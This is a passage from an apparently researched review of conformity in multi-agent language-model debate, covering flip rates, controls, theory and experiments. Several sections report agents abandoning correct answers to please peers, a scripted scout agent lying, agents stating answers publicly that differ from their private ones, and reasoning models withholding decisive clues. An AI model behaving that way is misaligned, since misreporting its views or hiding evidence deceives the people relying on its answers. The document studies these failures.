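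How often a model changes its answer without other agents also depends on the wording of the request. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each GPQA-Diamond question three times with identical prompts, and two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. When they showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to answer "again", it changed 8.8% of answers, compared with 16.7% when they asked it to "reconsider". A control therefore has to use the same wording as the debate it is meant to match.

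Subtracting one flip rate from the other also doesn't give the number of changes that peers cause, because seeing peers' answers can lead an agent to keep its own. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% of its answers on disputed MMLU-Pro questions when it reconsidered alone, but only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers. Subtraction would give peers a negative effect, even though 38.7% of the stable Qwen agents switched to a peer's answer. On a smaller scale, at least 447 of the GPT-4o agents that changed alone kept their answer in the answers-only version, whether by chance or because they saw that others agreed with them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more stable on the same test. It changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and conformity was more common than these changes.

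A further experiment avoids these problems by varying only the peers. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent had a wrong but stable answer, and ran the answers-only version four times for each. In the first run, all four peers were wrong. In the second, one gave the right answer while the other three still agreed on a wrong one, and the last two runs added more support for the right answer. Accuracy rose at every step. The question and the agent's starting answer stayed the same, so the peers' answers must have caused the rise. The researchers had to know the right answers to build these groups, so the experiment tests the mechanism but is not a method anyone could use in practice.

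Long prompts can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to agreement, so *The Cost of Consensus* includes a second control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Ten copies of Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% on GSM-Hard after reconsidering alone, 31.3% after reading unrelated reasoning and 20.7% after debating. Unrelated text alone therefore lowered accuracy by 17 points, compared with 27.6 for debate. Comparing debate only with reconsidering alone would have attributed the whole drop to the peers' views. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, controls for length differently, by replacing a peer's argument with neutral filler of the same length. On opinion questions, Qwen3.8-27B endorsed its earlier position less strongly after the argument than after the filler.

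Changes made in debate also tend to happen earlier than changes made in the second look. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer right after reading the prompt, before writing any reasoning. Among answers that changed in debate, this forced answer already matched the final one 65.4% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% for Gemma-4-E4B. Among answers that changed in the second look, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. If debate only gave agents another chance to think, the two sets of figures should have been similar.

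### Which agents had a correct peer to learn from

The opportunities for harmful and corrective flips were unequal, so their near-even split does not mean that agents responded equally to right and wrong peers. On a disputed question, a right agent always has at least one wrong peer, but a wrong agent may have no right one. Of the 1,811 wrong agents that were stable alone, 891 (49%) had no correct peer and only 205 (11%) had a majority of correct peers.

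Hao and colleagues therefore compared the 1,466 stable right agents with the 920 stable wrong agents that had at least one correct peer. In the answers-only version, 20.1% of the right agents adopted a wrong answer and 37.9% of the wrong agents adopted the right one. This comparison makes debate look better at correcting agents than it is, because the right agents had more peers who agreed with them. Three of the four peers shared the agent's answer in 52% of the right cases but only 29% of the wrong ones, and agents with that much support rarely change their answers.

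To remove this difference, the researchers calculated the rates separately for agents with zero, one, two and three supporters, then averaged each group's rates using the same weights. The weights were the proportions of agents with each number of supporters in the two groups combined (11.6%, 19.2%, 25.8% and 43.5%). After this adjustment, wrong agents adopted the right answer 33.1% of the time and right agents adopted a wrong one 24.4% of the time, a difference of almost 9 points. With reasoning included, the rates were about 40% and 32%, a difference of just over 8 points.

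| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Right agent adopts a wrong answer: answers only → with reasoning | Wrong agent adopts the right answer: answers only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% → 95.9% | 60.1% → 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% → 61.3% | 47.9% → 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% → 24.9% | 34.0% → 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% → 6.5% | 18.9% → 14.8% |

The top row goes against the average. A right agent with no supporters gave way 68.4% of the time when it saw only answers, and 95.9% of the time (94 cases out of 98) when it also read the arguments. A group most needs an agent to hold out in this situation. However, right and wrong agents in the rows with little support are not quite comparable, because a lone right agent faces four wrong peers, while a lone wrong agent may face one correct peer and three others who are also wrong.

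In the bottom row, the two situations do mirror each other, with four agents on one side and one on the other. When agents saw only answers, a single right peer won over members of the majority three times as often as a single wrong peer did, and about twice as often when they also saw reasoning. This is decent evidence that agents are somewhat more likely to adopt an answer because it is right. But about 5.5 of the 8.7 points by which correction leads in the answers-only version come from this row, where a single flip leaves the majority unchanged.

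These rates come only from disputed questions and would badly overstate how often GPT-4o gives up right answers in general. In another test, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had each answered correctly, whether or not the question was disputed. They told each model that three anonymous peers had chosen the same wrong answer and one had chosen the right one. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 5.1% of cases, compared with 41.6% for correct GPT-4o agents with one supporter on disputed questions. Qwen3-Plus abandoned its answer in 2.9% of cases.

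### Wrong answers with more and more reasoning

Hao and colleagues also tested how much a peer's reasoning adds to the influence of its answer. They built 500 cases in which the prompt presented a correct answer as the agent's own earlier answer and showed one peer supporting a particular wrong answer. The peer's message took four forms: the answer alone, the answer with an assertion in its favour, the answer with generic text, and the answer with a detailed but mistaken argument about the question. The generic text resembled reasoning but had no content. In one example, the peer recommends an option because "there is no clear reason to exclude it". In a typical mistaken argument, the peer goes through the symptoms of a patient with blocked sinuses and concludes that she has an immune disorder.

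The table gives the share of final answers that were correct. Every case began with a correct answer in the prompt, so each figure would be 100% if no answers had changed.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 32.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Answer and assertion | 34.6% | 73.2% | 59.8% |
| Answer and generic text | 20.8% | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Answer and mistaken argument | 10.8% | 59.6% | 40.8% |

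All three models adopted the peer's wrong answer most often when it came with the mistaken argument. Compared with the generic text, the argument raised adoption by 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Qwen. The generic text had no consistent effect compared with the assertion. It raised adoption by 13.4 points for GPT-4o, lowered it by 12.0 for DeepSeek and barely changed it for Qwen. Perhaps DeepSeek treats generic text as a sign of a weak answer, but the messages also differed in length and format, so the reason is unclear.

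The levels in this table are a poor guide to ordinary debate, because the researchers chose cases in which agents were likely to be susceptible. GPT-4o's real first answer was wrong in 247 of the 500 cases, and in 193 of those it was the same answer that the peer later supported. GPT-4o may therefore often have been returning to its own view when it appeared to give way to the peer. DeepSeek and Qwen received starting answers based on GPT-4o's work rather than their own.

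A smaller version of the experiment shows how much selection can distort such results. The researchers picked 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept a right answer both in the second look and after seeing a peer's answer. Generic text then moved 29.7% of these seemingly resistant agents to the wrong answer, and a mistaken argument moved 54.5%. But in a fresh run on the same cases, with somewhat different prompts and materials, the peer's answer alone moved 45.5%, so many of the agents had not been resistant in any lasting sense. Generic text moved 50.3%, hardly more than the 48.3% for a plain assertion, while the mistaken argument moved 72.4%. The specific wrong argument therefore still had a persuasive effect of its own in the repeat, but generic text did not.

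### Predicting and discouraging harmful flips

If harmful flips were predictable, a system could shield the agents most at risk. The other agents' answers predict these flips much better than an agent's own confidence does. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o rated its right answers at 99.5 on average and its wrong ones at 97.2. A simple statistical model ranked the stable right agents by risk using four facts about the other agents' answers, such as how many peers agreed with the agent and how many backed the most popular wrong answer. It scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four features that left out the peers' answers, such as the agent's confidence and the length of its reasoning, scored 0.48.

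Hao and colleagues then reran the riskiest fifth of these agents with an added instruction to change their first answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong, and not merely because others had chosen differently. Harmful flips fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. The instruction made no significant difference among agents picked at random or ranked at low risk.

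This success depended on knowing the answers, because every agent in the test had started out right and making agents more stubborn could only help. A working system would not know which agents were right, so the researchers ran a second test without using that knowledge. They applied the same instruction to the 20% of all 5,200 pairs that were most likely to adopt a peer's answer, only 19.4% of which had started out right. Adoption fell by 9.0 points, of which 2.1 points were changes from a wrong answer to the right one. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. It would have risen if the other 6.9 points had all been right answers saved, so many of the prevented changes must have been from one wrong answer to another.

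### Why some studies find more harm than repair

Wynn and colleagues saw more harmful flips than corrective ones, while Hao and colleagues saw slightly fewer. Starting accuracy can explain much of this difference. In the answers-only version, 20.1% of stable right agents adopted a wrong answer, and a nearly equal 19.3% of all stable wrong agents adopted the right one. Corrective flips outnumbered harmful ones because the researchers had selected disputed questions, on which most first answers were wrong. If the same agents had started 75% correct and flipped at the same rates, harmful flips would have outnumbered corrective ones by about three to one.

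The higher corrective rate after standardisation covers only wrong agents with a correct peer. About half of the stable wrong agents had no such peer, so harm could still outweigh correction in the debate as a whole. Qu and colleagues did supply correct peers and still found more harm than correction, but they used much smaller models and gave them no arguments to read.

Results also vary by model and task, even under the same procedure. These are the shares of right answers lost and wrong answers corrected from one round to the next in *The Cost of Consensus*, where ten copies of a model debated. MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

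| Model | GSM-Hard: lost / repaired | MMLU-Hard: lost / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% / 18.8% | 12.9% / 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% / 8.0% | 21.4% / 15.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% / 10.7% | 14.8% / 17.7% |

On both tests, Qwen corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it abandoned right ones, while Llama did the opposite. On arithmetic, Ministral abandoned right answers at almost seven times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones, but on the other test it corrected wrong answers at a slightly higher rate than it abandoned right ones. The number of rounds may also matter, since Hao and colleagues ran one exchange and Wynn and colleagues ran two.

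## How a wrong majority or a persistent peer draws in the rest

To explain why the same debate procedure improves one model's answers and worsens another's, researchers need an account of how an agent weighs what it reads, because counting how often agents change their answers doesn't explain the difference. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) gives a mathematical account in which an agent treats its peers' replies as evidence about the question, and enough similar replies can outweigh the question itself.

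### Replies as evidence

The theory borrows from work on why a model does a task better after reading a few worked examples. According to that work, the model infers an underlying idea that could have produced the examples, called a *latent concept*, and writes an answer that fits it. Estornell and Liu propose that peers' replies play the same role as the examples. In the earlier jacket problem, one concept is that each percentage applies to the current price, which gives £48, and another is that equal percentages cancel out, which gives £50.

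Let *x* be the question, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ the replies from the last round (including the agent's own), θ a concept and *s* a possible next reply. All the probabilities are those of the agent's own model. Then:

P(*s* | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) ∝ Σ P(*s* | θ) · P(*x* | θ) · P(θ) · [P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ)], summed over all concepts θ

Without the product in square brackets, the formula describes what the agent would write if it had no peers. It favours concepts that are plausible in general and fit the question. The product, which Estornell and Liu call the "skew" caused by other agents, gives more weight to concepts that would have produced the peers' replies and less to the rest.

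This result depends on two assumptions. Estornell and Liu state the first: once an agent has inferred a concept, the question and replies have no further influence on what it writes, so P(*s* | θ, *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = P(*s* | θ). Real agents can break this rule, as in Du and colleagues' concert problem, where an agent copied a calculation it had just criticised. The second assumption, that the replies are independent given the concept, enters in the proof when they multiply the replies' probabilities. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and after round 1 they have also read each other's work. Five matching replies are therefore weaker evidence than five independent ones, but an agent that follows the formula treats them as independent.

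Suppose that the jacket question alone favours the right concept by 9 to 1, and that each reply is twice as likely under the concept it expresses as under the other. The odds on the right concept are then 9 × 2^(right replies − wrong replies). After two right replies and three wrong ones, the odds are 4.5 to 1, so the agent's next reply follows the right concept 82% of the time. This falls to 53% after one right reply and four wrong ones, and to 22% after five wrong ones. Group size also matters, because the odds depend on the difference between the two counts, not their ratio. If 50 agents split 20 to 30, the same ratio as two to three, the next reply follows the right concept less than 1% of the time.

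### What the theorems establish

The main theorem about majorities concerns *m* replies that all point to the same concept θ′. As *m* grows, the relative probability of any two next replies approaches what θ′ alone would give:

P(*s*₁ | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) / P(*s*₂ | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) → P(*s*₁ | θ′) / P(*s*₂ | θ′)

The question and the dissenting replies no longer appear on the right-hand side. To prove this, Estornell and Liu treat the *m* replies as identical, so every concept's weight contains the probability of that reply raised to the power *m*. Each rival concept's weight relative to θ′ then contains a fraction below one raised to the power *m*, which shrinks to zero as *m* grows. The argument doesn't depend on whether θ′ is true, so a right majority dominates in the same way as a wrong one.

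A second theorem states that as the number of identical agents in a group grows, the probability that a round of debate changes the leading concept falls to zero. The published proof shows only that the agents agree on a concept within a round. The claim that the leading concept persists between rounds follows if replies written from a concept are, on average, best explained by that concept, which is a reasonable assumption when the agents are copies of one model.

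Estornell and Liu's third theorem proves that the expected proportion of correct final answers falls as more agents have the same misconception. An agent has a misconception about the true concept θ* if a wrong concept θ′ explains more than half of the questions that come from θ* better than θ* does. In their example, several models recognise that the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" is about West Virginia but confuse West Virginia with Virginia, and all give the same wrong answer. The theorem does not imply that debate makes a misconception worse, because a vote on the first answers would also become less accurate as more agents had the misconception.

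For a debate among three or five agents, the theory predicts which way answers will shift but not the point at which agents will switch. The first two theorems describe what happens as numbers grow without limit, and in the first the number of opposing replies stays fixed. Neither implies that three wrong agents must persuade two right ones.

Estornell and Liu tested how a majority influences older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. They showed a model eleven replies to each question and varied how many argued for a target answer, with the rest arguing for a different one. The more replies supported the target, the more often the model gave it. On arithmetic and TruthfulQA, the target was always wrong. On MMLU it was always option A, and on a set of yes-or-no questions it was always "yes", so the majority was sometimes right on those tests.

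The researchers also tried passing along only the replies that differed most from one another. This "diversity pruning" weakened the majority's pull, as the theory predicts. But in debates among six copies of a model, pruning alone was less accurate than ordinary debate in 13 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. Six Mistral agents scored 65% on MMLU with ordinary debate and 58% with pruning. A plausible reason is that majorities on these tests are more often right than wrong, so removing similar replies also removes good evidence. Their full method, which also selects replies for relevance and has a model correct errors in them, beat ordinary debate in most cases.

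### Starting in the majority or the minority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, sorted agents by their position before each exchange. They used logic puzzles in which every player is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. Teams of three or four agents, usually different models, discussed one player at a time, and each agent then kept or revised its answer about that player.

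Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, whatever the model. Agents that started in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6% in one team. Some of these agents may have had no correct dissenter to listen to, because a wrong majority in a team of three can include everyone, or the third agent can be wrong in a different way.

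Wu and colleagues also report that agents in a correct minority kept their answer more often than agents in a wrong minority corrected theirs. This difference in the puzzles may be inertia, since an agent that never changed its answer would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The researchers themselves interpret it as a bias towards the agent's initial position. On three of the four datasets in *Group Perspective Matters*, however, Qwen3-8B agents in a wrong minority joined the correct majority more often than those in a correct minority resisted the wrong one.

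Despite the influence of wrong majorities, the share of these puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four players, from 6.0% to 46.7% with six, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. One reason may be that many debates began with no majority to follow. Teams whose first answers showed no clear majority finished more accurate than others, after allowing for factors such as puzzle size and initial accuracy. Some of the improvement may also come from reworking the puzzle one player at a time, since the comparison is with the agents' first attempts and not with a second attempt without peers.

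Models rarely moved from a wrong majority to the right answer, but these moves had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy, and the association grew with puzzle size. Much of this follows from how votes are counted, since one such move can reverse the vote in a team of three.

### The size of the majority and its record

In a real debate, an agent may follow its peers because they are numerous or because they have been right before. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do As We Do, Not As You Think*, built a test called BenchForm to vary these two influences separately. Its 3,299 multiple-choice questions test reasoning or language understanding. A model answers each question alone and, in a separate run, after six scripted peers have given their choices without reasons.

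In the simplest misleading condition, all six peers choose the same wrong answer. In another, the model sees the peers answer five earlier questions correctly and then all answer the current one incorrectly. In a third, the peers answer the earlier questions incorrectly and the current one correctly. The model is not told which answers were correct. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model got right alone but wrong in each condition.

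| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Wrong peers, good record | Right peers, bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |

GPT-4o and both Llama models followed wrong peers more often when those peers had a good record, and Llama3-70B did so three times as often. The record made little difference to Qwen2-72B, while Gemma and the small Qwen model followed the wrong answer less often.

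Weng and colleagues call all three figures "conformity rates", but the last column measures distrust, because a model goes wrong there by rejecting the answer that every peer gives. Qwen2-7B has one of the lowest rates in that column because it follows almost any group, including one that has just been wrong five times.

The same confusion affects the study's best-known result on group size. When the majority shrank from six peers to three, Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, while cutting the history from five rounds to one lowered it only to about 62%. Size therefore mattered more than history, but these figures come from the condition where the majority is right. When the peers were wrong but had a good record, lengthening the history from one round to five raised the model's rate from 33.9% to 44.4%.

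Asch found that one truthful partner greatly reduced conformity in people, and a single dissenter also greatly reduced it in Llama3-70B. But Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one peer gave the right answer against a wrong majority. The dissenting peer had been wrong in earlier rounds of this test, so the model may have taken the peer's support for an answer as a reason to avoid that answer.

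Larger models were generally more independent. Qwen2-7B answered correctly in both conditions with a history on 19.6% of the questions it could answer alone, compared with 57.6% for Qwen2-72B. When peers with a good record were wrong, asking the models to double-check cut Llama3-70B's rate of conforming from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen often reconsidered and switched to the majority's answer.

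Some of the changes in all these figures will be random variation, because the two answers come from separate runs. The model also sees the peers' answers before committing to its own, whereas in a debate it would have committed first.

### Following the group or losing the thread

Agents can make many harmful flips even when they do not follow the majority. *The Cost of Consensus* distinguishes the two by measuring how often an agent gave the answer that was most common among its peers in the previous round. It also measures agreement at the end of the debate, defined as the average share of the ten agents that gave the most common answer. The table compares debate with the paper's two controls, reconsidering alone and reading unrelated text.

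| Test and model | Gave peers' most common answer | Agreement alone | Agreement after unrelated text | Agreement after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4% | 73.0% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4% | 46.5% | 40.1% | 67.6% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 26.5% | 55.2% | 48.7% | 42.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 81.7% | 80.5% | 90.1% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 79.6% |
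| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 80.5% | 84.1% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points compared with reconsidering alone, while unrelated text lowered it slightly. The extra agreement therefore came from what the peers wrote about the problem, not from the longer prompt.

Ministral behaved differently on arithmetic. It had a very high rate of harmful flips but seldom gave its peers' most common answer, and its agents agreed with each other less after debate than after reconsidering alone. Showing them unrelated text had a similar but smaller effect, so they were apparently losing track of their own calculations rather than conforming. This case doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that following the majority best predicted how often a group's vote missed a right answer that one of its agents had given. Ministral on arithmetic had the lowest rate of following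 and the largest share of missed answers, 32.3 percentage points.

The paper gives two descriptions of the rate in the first column: abandoning independent reasoning for the popular answer, and adopting the popular answer from the previous round. If the rate also counts agents that already held the popular answer, a figure of 85.5% partly reflects earlier agreement.

A few peers produced most of the effect. Qwen agents gave the most common answer on GSM-Hard 69.4% of the time after reading two peers' replies and 73.4% after reading all nine. On MMLU-Hard, the figures were 77.2% and 85.5%. The prompt listed peers in order of stated confidence, and the agents favoured the one at the top, so part of the effect came from a single prominent reply.

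### A single peer that never gives way

A single wrong agent among several right ones usually changes its answer during debate, because it reads a series of replies that contradict it. A peer that keeps its wrong answer whatever it reads repeats the same mistake to the others every round. If each reading had a constant 10% chance of persuading a right agent, 41% of right agents would give way at least once within five rounds. In practice the chance probably falls, since agents that resist the first time tend to have firmer answers.

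The effect of repetition also depends on how much of the debate stays in the prompt. If an agent reads only the latest replies, the fifth repetition looks the same as the first. If it reads the whole history, Estornell and Liu's formula gives a reply the same weight whether one agent states it four times or four agents state it once each. Agreement among four agents should count for more, because they might have reached the answer separately, while repetition adds no evidence. An experiment could test whether models make this distinction by showing them the same wrong replies under one name or several.

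Several agents that agree on a wrong answer have another advantage over a lone persistent one, which is that fewer agents are left to support the right answer. With four right agents and one persistent wrong one, each right agent still has three peers on its side. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o agents in that position adopted a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time after reading the arguments. At that rate, if the agents act independently, the chance that two or more of the four give way in the same round and create a wrong majority is about 2%. The risk grows over rounds, since an agent that gives way joins the wrong side and leaves each remaining right agent with one fewer supporter. In a debate between two agents, such as the one about the concert, the right agent has no peers to support it.

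Anthropic ran a related test on much stronger models for its August 2026 report *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of the report, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions in a row using information from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned that a scout might lie, but the scouts' facts partly overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. Newer models were better at working out which scout to distrust, and closed part of the gap between believing every scout and knowing the liar from the start. Because the liar told different lies about different decisions, the test measures how well a model tracks a source's record, not how it responds to a repeated claim.

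### Dissent that agents keep to themselves

A minority with the right answer can persuade others only if it states that answer. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, modelled groups in which agents may hide their disagreement. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees the public answers of several others. If most of those match its private answer, it states that answer. If they don't, it conforms with probability *c*, stating the majority's answer and, with probability *a*, also adopting it privately. If it doesn't conform, it states its own answer and may reconsider. The probability that it reconsiders rises with the amount of disagreement it sees, up to a maximum of ρ, and reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability *r*.

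Consider a few right agents in a group that is otherwise wrong. Those that hide their view are converted at a rate of *ca* per round. Those that speak up face complete disagreement, so they reconsider with probability ρ and end up wrong with probability 1 − *r*. But each of them also leads some of the others to reconsider, which wins an average of ρ*r* new right agents. The net gain from speaking up is therefore γ = ρ*r* − ρ(1 − *r*) = ρ(2*r* − 1), and the right minority grows if:

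(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < *c** = γ/(γ + *a*)

With *a* = 0.5, ρ = 1 and *r* = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and the critical rate *c** is about 55%. If agents hide their dissent 40% of the time, speaking up adds 0.36 for each right agent and silence subtracts 0.20, so the minority grows. At 70%, speaking up adds 0.18 and silence subtracts 0.35, so the minority dies out. The minority can grow only if reconsideration leads to the truth more often than to error. Otherwise the critical rate is zero, and the minority can't grow even if agents never hide their dissent. The threshold also requires agents to see at least three others, because a single reply is always the majority of what its reader sees.

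Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists designed for human groups. In these tasks, the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining clues that different members hold. The researchers gave some agents enough evidence to solve the task alone, which created a correct minority. In each round, an agent posted a recommendation and at most one clue. The researchers also asked it the same question separately and told it no one would see the answer.

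The further a group's rate of hidden dissent lay above its own critical rate, the less the group gained from discussion. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. The relationship also appeared on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, MuSiQue, it was unclear, and reconsidering did more harm than good. Forcing agents to state the majority's answer every time nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing them to state their own answer every time improved only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The other three rarely gave different answers in public and in private, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal.

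That last result is consistent with a weakness in the measure. An agent counts as withholding dissent if its previous private answer differed from the majority's and its new public answer matches it. This includes agents whose new private answer also matches, though they may have been persuaded. Models that reason at length before answering often changed both answers together, so for them the measured rate is weak evidence of withheld dissent. Switching their reasoning off made them less likely to adopt the majority's answer privately and increased the gain from discussion. Reasoning models also tended to share clues that supported their own choice and leave out those that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

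The mathematical model does not include such clues, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong initial majority. Groups recovered when hidden clues came out, which suggests that new facts can help a correct minority more than its disagreement alone.

Anthropic's report also used hidden-profile tasks, in which four agents chose between job candidates, investments or properties. According to 冷眸, across 400 runs per model, groups voted for the best option about 17–18% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, 36% with Sonnet 5 and 85% with Mythos 5. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Stronger models were therefore much better at using what only some members knew, although even the best group scored about 15 points below the single agent. Agents need to listen to an outlier in this task but be suspicious of one in the scout test,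 so training a model to be more or less trusting in general could improve one result and worsen the other.

### From a slight lean to a consensus

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports on a *Science Advances* study in which agents reached a consensus by adopting the popular choice without outside prompting. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses equations that physicists developed for magnets to explain how a small initial preference can grow into such a consensus. In a magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat disturbs the alignment. When the material cools below a critical temperature, its atoms abruptly align in one direction, a change called a *phase transition*.

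For agents choosing between two options, let *m* be the average choice, where +1 means that all pick one option, −1 that all pick the other, and 0 an even split. Let *k* be the number of peers each agent sees, λ the strength of its conformity, *h* its own lean and *T* the sampling temperature, which sets how random its replies are. In a large group of identical agents:

*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(λ*k* · *m*(*t*) + *h*) / *T*]

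The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1. The critical point is λ*k*/*T* = 1. Suppose agents have no lean of their own (*h* = 0) and start with a 55–45 split. If λ*k*/*T* is 0.8, the split fades to 52–48 after four rounds. If it is 2, the split grows to 93–7. The correct answer affects the equation only through *h*, so above the critical point a wrong majority can sustain itself even when each agent leans slightly towards the right answer. In groups of three to ten agents, chance variation turns the sharp threshold into a gradual change.

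Okawa tested 11 models on tasks that have no correct answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I or assigning jobs to a man or a woman. At low temperatures, even a weak bias often grew into near-complete agreement within a few rounds. Higher temperatures suppressed this effect. The same pattern appeared when ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents picked stocks and when copies of GPT-3.5 judged chatbots' replies. The stock portfolios became heavily American, and the judges favoured replies written by GPT-3.5. Both groups performed worse at temperatures below 0.5.

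Low temperature makes each agent repeat its own favourite choice, so copies with the same lean will agree even if they ignore their peers (λ = 0). Growth of the bias from round to round is therefore better evidence that the agents influenced one another. When Okawa estimated λ on the job-assignment task, DeepSeek conformed most, but the GPT models had negative values, meaning that they tended to move slightly away from the group. The GPT models' biased agreement on that task probably came more from the lean each copy already had than from peer influence.

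Raising the temperature is also a doubtful remedy when a question has a correct answer, since randomness can disrupt both bias and sound reasoning. In *The Cost of Consensus*, raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 had no consistent effect on how often Qwen agents gave the most common answer. The rate rose 3.4 points on GSM-Hard and fell 4.6 points on MMLU-Hard.

Mixing different models weakened the biased consensus. Across a range of added biases, three copies of one model reached average choices between −0.7 and 0.5, while mixed groups of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. The models' different leanings partly cancel out, and some models respond to the group more strongly than others. But on questions with right answers, adding a weaker model can lower accuracy, as it did in Wynn and colleagues' Llama groups.

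## Whether an agent that gives way has changed its mind

An agent that switches from a correct answer to its peers' wrong one may have accepted the wrong answer, or may only be stating it. If it is only stating the wrong answer, asking the agent in private or examining the model's internal activity might still recover the correct one.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955) drew this distinction in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Under *informational* influence, people accept what others say "as evidence about reality", and under *normative* influence, they meet others' expectations. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's line test with students who faced a unanimous wrong answer on 24 judgments. Students sitting with the group went along with the wrong answer 7.1 times on average, and students who answered by pressing buttons behind partitions did so 5.9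 times. When the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, button-pressers averaged 12.5 errors, and about half of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Students who wrote down their own answer first averaged between 1.4 and 2.5 errors.

A debate transcript can't show whether an agent was persuaded or only went along with the group, because the agent can write "the other solutions are right" in either case. Asking it afterwards produces only more text with the same limitation. When Weng and colleagues interviewed two models about their answers, the models sometimes admitted their peers' influence but kept their answer, and sometimes denied it but changed their answer.

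Researchers can instead vary the social situation, as Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. Six models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave each model a preference for one fruit and said that its peers preferred the other. Four models followed their peers more often when told that everyone would see their votes. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to this, but conformed much more when also told that the vote would affect its later evaluation. Five models also conformed more when told that their peers had seen the room, which is a reason to trust the peers' choice. Models can therefore respond to both normative and informational influence, but an ordinary debate prompt mentions neither an audience nor an evaluation. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found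 more conformity in its informational setting than in its normative one, and very little when the group's answer was far from the model's own.

### Comparing private and public answers

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, asked agents for their opinions in private before and after a debate and compared these with what the agents said during it. The agents were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with different national personas, in groups of five, and the questions came from opinion surveys about international relations. In groups that began split four to one, the lone agent gave its original opinion again in the final private interview 47% of the time. The agents that did so had voiced a different opinion during the debate at an average rate of 0.43. In groups split three, one and one, only 24% of the lone agents gave their original opinion again,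 but those agents had voiced a different one during the debate at an average rate of 0.64.

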